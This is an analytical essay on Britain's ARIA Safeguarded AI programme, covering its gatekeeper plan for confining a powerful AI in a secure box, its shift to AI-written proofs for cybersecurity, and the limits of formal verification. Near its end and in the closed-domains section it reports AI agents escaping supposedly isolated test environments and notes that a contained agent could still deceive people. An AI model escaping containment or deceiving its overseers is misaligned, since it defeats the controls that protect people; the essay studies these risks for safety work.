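The 2024 definition says that a specification should encode the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which runs a programme on guaranteed-safe AI, funds six teams to connect the technical work with social values, law and governance. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, they are to develop deliberation procedures, legal frameworks and mathematical constructions:

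- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI systems that follow the law.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute want to build a research field around better formal models of society.
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations studies how AI could help to govern organisations that develop advanced AI.
- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA research centre, work on verifying safety without exposing private information.
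- Markus Brill of the University of Warwick studies how to combine different people's safety preferences.
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on specifications that come out of public deliberation.

ARIA's page describes these aims but lists no publications, so it offers no evidence yet that any team has produced a specification a verifier could use.

A well-known difficulty in Brill's topic is that, whichever specification is chosen, a majority may prefer a different one. This does not happen if three equally large groups disagree only about whether to limit a risk to 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The middle figure is then a natural compromise, since a majority prefers it to either of the others. But specifications usually differ in more than one respect. Suppose the first group ranks three of them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two groups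 out of three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Most of the six projects concern how to choose, enforce or check a specification. Only Edelman and Lowe's appears from its title to be directly about modelling society. Even if a public assembly agreed unanimously that a chatbot may harm at most 1 user in 10,000, the developers could not prove that it stays within that limit without knowing how users respond to its answers.

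## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme and the turn to verified software

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme, appears to be the largest attempt so far to build guaranteed-safe AI. The six teams that ARIA funds to connect specifications with law and public deliberation are a small part of it. The programme started in mid-2024 and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Its first director was David Dalrymple, who was first author on the 2024 position paper. It originally aimed to demonstrate guarantees in physical industries such as energy and transport. Since then, ARIA has cancelled one of the programme's three parts, changed the programme's director, and shifted new funding for applications towards proving that software is secure.

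### The gatekeeper plan

The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped it would give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

In an April 2025 call for proposals, ARIA explained how this would work. To control a power grid, for example, engineers would write a world model and a safety specification with help from AI assistants of up to human-level ability. A far more capable AI system, too dangerous to release, would design a controller for the grid while confined to a secure box. It would also have to supply a proof that the controller met the specification in the world model and was the only correct solution, a requirement that Ammann also recommends.

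The first part of the programme was a set of open-source tools for writing models and checking proofs. ARIA funded 22 theory projects to define these tools' mathematical languages, in which experts could write sound over-approximations of many fields.

The second part was machine learning. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation, which would adapt leading AI models to write world models, reason consistently from them, verify plans, and train controllers that hand over to a cautious backup when verification fails. ARIA wanted this work to address the concern that even if people could specify real-world safety, AI systems that provably met the specification would not be economically competitive.

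For the third part, applications, ARIA (2024) set aside £5.4 million for a first round of trials in industry and £8.4 million for a second. ARIA expected to have narrowed the trials to between two and four fields by July 2026, and wanted deployable products or real pilots in each by the end of 2027.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The first big change was that ARIA called off the £18 million award shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained why in an interview on 28 November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Over the previous 12 months, every leading AI model had been more capable than he had expected. He now thought that many of the capabilities he had meant to pay for would "come online soon by default", which made a dedicated team much less valuable. He also thought ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million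 into the tools.

ARIA then cancelled the second round of physical trials, though it let the existing ones finish and considered extending a few. The trials were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of offering AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. ARIA's further reason for the cancellation was that AI progress had proved this assumption wrong.

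Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him as director. Martínez Suñé, who defended the 2024 paper against Dickson, is now the programme's science and technology lead. When ARIA announced the change of director, it named cybersecurity and microelectronics as the likely first targets.

In May 2026, ARIA published version 2.0 of the programme's thesis, which starts from the problem that AI agents now write software much faster than anyone can verify it. Ammann, who wrote the thesis, thinks early international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

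| Part | Original plan | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Languages and software for models, specifications and proofs | Expanded with the £18 million, and redesigned for AI agents as the main users |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit | Cancelled |
| Applications | £13.8 million for trials in physical industries | Second round cancelled; £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects |

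The cybersecurity teams use AI to write proofs about software that many other systems depend on. They work in eight-week cycles set by ARIA: they build and verify a component for six weeks, an independent red team attacks it for a week, and they spend the last week reviewing the results and choosing the next target. The eight projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Since September 2026, ARIA has accepted further proposals on a rolling basis. Dalrymple's favourite idea in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send over the internet data that once travelled on dedicated wires.

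### What the physical trials produced

Nine teams worked on the first round of applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One, led by the start-up HASH, studied medicine supply chains.

HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* reports figures on the research and the market, but none on the safety of a working system. During 2025 the team held more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 companies. It turned supply-chain processes into mathematical models, generated synthetic data, and described six possible uses, leaving the pilots for 2026. The benefits the paper quotes, such as 30% fewer rejected batches, are consultants' estimates for related methods.

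One of the six uses concerns medicines that must stay between 2 and 8 °C in transit. An AI system would predict when a shipment was about to get too warm, then reroute or pause it. HASH wants the system always to detect a breach of the temperature limits, and never to recommend anything that makes one more likely. The world model would have to cover the weather, delays along each route and how each product degrades. Another use is planning factories five to ten years ahead, for which HASH accepts that the system could only estimate probabilities under different assumptions.

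HASH found that the most consistent barrier to pilots was a lack of usable data, and that planners make critical decisions from experience that no computer system records. In ARIA's interview *HASH* (June 2026), the company's founder, Dei Vilkinsons, said that a supply chain that looks like a 10-step process may really have 50 steps and 20 branches.

This complicates Ammann's earlier claim that scientists understand supply chains well enough for guaranteed-safe AI. People do understand them, but much of what they know isn't written down, so modellers have to ask them before adding it to a world model.

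Power grids, her other example, have a firmer basis in physics. PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a trial in which many AI agents learn to coordinate car chargers, heat pumps and batteries. According to the team, grid operators haven't adopted this kind of learning because it lacks safety guarantees. In 2026 the team published a method for coordinating many devices within the network's limits, and showed how AI data centres could help stabilise the grid by changing how much power they use. Both seem useful, but the team doesn't claim a guarantee for either in its project summary. Neither team's account gives the kind of figure the programme was originally meant to produce, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of a spoiled shipment or a blackout.

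### Faster AI or easier problems

ARIA attributes its change of direction mainly to the speed of AI progress. That is a good reason to drop the machine-learning phase, since the next commercial models may already have the abilities that its £18 million would have paid for. It is a weaker reason to leave physical applications, because if AI will soon be good at writing world models, guarantees for power grids should get easier and trials of them more worthwhile.

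ARIA has other reasons for that second move. Dalrymple came to expect AI to change society sooner, so the programme needed results sooner, and he noted that feedback is much faster in information technology. AI is also making cyberattacks cheaper, which makes defences more urgent. These reasons don't imply that physical guarantees are out of reach. ARIA still intends to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature, and it is considering another call for applications in 2027. Its theorists are still working on models that combine continuous physics with chance and Knightian uncertainty.

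Alternatively, ARIA may have conceded the critics' point that guarantees work best in closed domains. ARIA hasn't given this as its reason, so this is an inference, but its cybersecurity call supports it. There, ARIA argues that someone who attacks purely through a network can only send bits, so the ways in are "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". The same can't be said of a supply chain. Even for computers, ARIA gets a closed domain only by excluding social engineering, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels, such as a chip's power use revealing secrets. These exclusions cover real dangers, as shown by several incidents in 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems from test environments that their developers had assumed were isolated.

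In its new thesis, ARIA also lowers its aim for the most open-ended fields. It suggests that a verifier may have to check models of the climate, epidemics or the economy for consistency instead of correctness. Smith argued in 1985 that a proof of correctness only ever established "relative consistency".

The two readings overlap, because software gives fast feedback partly because it is a closed domain. A red team can attack a firewall thousands of times in a week, whereas a grid operator may wait years for the storm that tests a model. The evidence supports the limited concession that guarantees are likely to succeed first in software. It doesn't show that the physical trials failed, since ARIA cancelled the second round while the first was still running. But the decision limits what the programme can contribute to the wider argument. Critics mostly doubt that anyone can model physical and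 social systems well enough, and a secure firewall will provide little evidence about that.

### What a software proof covers

Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars rover, whose engineers verified its code but not its landing, shows how much a proof about software can leave out. Historically, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50% to

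0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4, or 40%.

The figures for cybersecurity are similar. ARIA estimates that purely technical attacks account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks worldwide. The rest comes from attacks that rely on phishing, other kinds of social engineering or compromised suppliers, which perfect code wouldn't stop. The problem is worse than on Mars in one respect, because attackers who can't break the code can start deceiving staff, whereas fixing a spacecraft's software doesn't make its parachute more likely to fail. ARIA responds that defenders could then concentrate on the remaining attacks, and that each successful attack would cost more to carry out.

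A proof about source code also assumes that the compiler translates the code correctly and that the chip runs it as intended, so the programme's interest extends to microelectronics. Chip designers usually describe a chip's instructions in hundreds of pages of prose, and the ambiguities show up when two versions of the chip behave differently. ARIA wants to extend proofs down through the compiled program to the hardware design, so that attackers have fewer unverified layers to exploit. Rowhammer, which flips bits in memory chips, attacks one of these lower layers.

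In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that coordinate several computers. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or make them return wrong results. They found none in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, for example where a program saves a file or sends a message over the network. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. They then wrote tests aimed at these weak points, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

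This fits Paulson's observation that bugs don't turn up in the verified code itself, and it shows why ARIA also pays for a red team. ARIA accepts that a specification may be incomplete, designers may have missed a real method of attack, and the unverified parts may not behave as assumed.

Verified software can still make a large practical difference. From 2012 to 2017, the American defence research agency DARPA ran a programme called HACMS, which built verified flight-control software for several vehicles, including a manned helicopter. Expert red teams could not break it, according to Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026). The proofs were meant to keep intruders out, and they seem to have done so, though the helicopter could still have crashed in bad weather. Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive.

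### Whether AI's help comes too late

Dickson's fourth challenge is that AI won't help much with guaranteed safety until it is too late. In 2024 he expected AI to get better at finding proofs, but he saw little evidence that it would soon help with modelling and specification, which he thought were the hardest problems. Experts had already put millions of hours into physics, biology and brain scanning without coming close to the models that guarantees would need, so adding many AI systems of expert human ability might not change much. He concluded that major help would come with superintelligent AI, if at all, and that the most serious threats would arrive before then.

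This has turned out too pessimistic about the labour of proving. Verifying seL4, the operating-system core, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. ARIA cites a 2025 benchmark in which ordinary AI models had to write a program for each of 12,504 formal specifications and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Verus, which verifies Rust programs, and 27% in Lean.

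The benchmark doesn't test whether AI can write the specifications, since the models were given them. The proof checker rejects failed attempts, so they waste only computing time. ARIA says this lets people use AI's speed without having to trust AI.

Ammann reports a 2026 result in which a team at the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, used general-purpose AI to translate the compression library zlib into Lean. Zlib is found in almost every computer. The AI had no special training in theorem proving, yet the team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original data.

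So AI has given substantial help with proofs well before superintelligence, but it is less clear whether the help has come in time. Proofs can protect against AI-assisted hacking, a serious threat that already exists. ARIA notes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, one of the most carefully secured operating systems. ARIA's first cybersecurity projects are due to run until November 2027, and verified components will protect systems only once people install them.

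Dickson's argument about expert-level AI depends on what is in short supply. A million more experts would help enormously where skilled labour is scarce, as it was for seL4, but extra mathematicians can do much less where the shortage is of data about human cells or knowledge that supply-chain planners have never written down. His challenge therefore still holds for most of the physical and social threats he had in mind.

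### Whether cheaper proofs improve the models

Proofs that take less work to produce do help modellers indirectly. People often simplify a model so that the prover can handle it, and a faster prover lets them keep more detail. They can also find out which assumptions matter. For example, if a proof that a ship will keep its steering rests on 40 assumptions, engineers could drop one at a time and have an AI system look for a proof from the other 39. If it finds a proof in 35 of the 40 cases, none of those 35 assumptions is essential on its own, though the engineers may not be able to drop them all together. They could then check the other five most carefully.

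The proofs don't show whether those five assumptions are true or whether a sixth is missing. For supply chains, HASH tries to find out by interviewing people and collecting data. AI can help with this too, and ARIA is paying for tools that turn experts' knowledge into formal models. But a proof checker gives much less protection against mistakes in this work, because if an AI system writes a faulty specification, the checker may correctly confirm that the program meets it.

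Even a good specification can promise less than it seems to. The zlib theorem has the form

decompress(compress(x)) = x, for every file x.

Two programs that both return their input unchanged would satisfy this formula but save no space. The formula also doesn't cover files that the compressor could never have produced, which are the kind an attacker might send. The programmers have to think of these cases and add a requirement for each.

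ARIA recognises that as proofs become easier to produce, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. It also says the benefit from AI still depends on how aligned and reliable the systems are. People can therefore use AI to produce proofs quickly without trusting it, but they can't do the same for models.

Easier verification can even make errors in a model more dangerous, because it lets an AI planner search more plans for one that passes only because of those errors. In the earlier example, a planner that could choose the worst of a million approved plans had up to a 1 in 10 chance of causing harm. If it could verify only 100 plans, the limit would be 1 in 100,000.

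### Verified tools and the AI itself

Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. He doubts that explicitly written software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He therefore expects people to keep using it for those tasks, so someone will have to deal with the risks.

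He also thinks AI won't remain just a tool for long. Once a company releases an AI tool, somebody will ask it for the best next action, written as commands for a robot. He points out that they can then turn the tool into an agent with a trivial loop of running the commands, reporting the result and asking again.

Proponents answer the first objection by saying that a guarantee doesn't have to replace machine learning. An AI system can train a neural network to control a power grid and also supply a *certificate* that is much easier to check than to find. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns a number to every state of the grid, with zero for the stable state. If a checker confirms that the number keeps falling towards zero in the model, the modelled grid must settle down, however complicated the neural network is. ARIA still funds work on such certificates, but it cancelled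 the machine-learning phase, which was supposed to show that systems of this kind could compete with ordinary AI. That phase would have been ARIA's most direct test of Hatfield-Dodds's objection.

The gatekeeper was meant to answer the second objection, because without direct access to the most dangerous AI system, the public could not have turned it into an agent. This works only if developers keep such systems off the open market. ARIA has now abandoned that assumption, which brings it closer to Hatfield-Dodds's view.

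The case for the programme is now more modest. Ammann compares the work to the repairs that thousands of teams made before the year 2000, when many computers might have misread the date. She wants to harden critical software before AI-assisted attackers reach it, and she doesn't claim that this makes the AI systems themselves safe. Some of the work could also help contain AI agents, since ARIA wants provably secure barriers that limit the damage when an attack succeeds. Like the tamper-proof lock on a DNA synthesiser, such a barrier can work without anyone understanding the agent's neural network. But it blocks only the routes its designers modelled. An agent with permission to send email can still deceive the people who read it, so someone also has to work on what the agent is trying to do.
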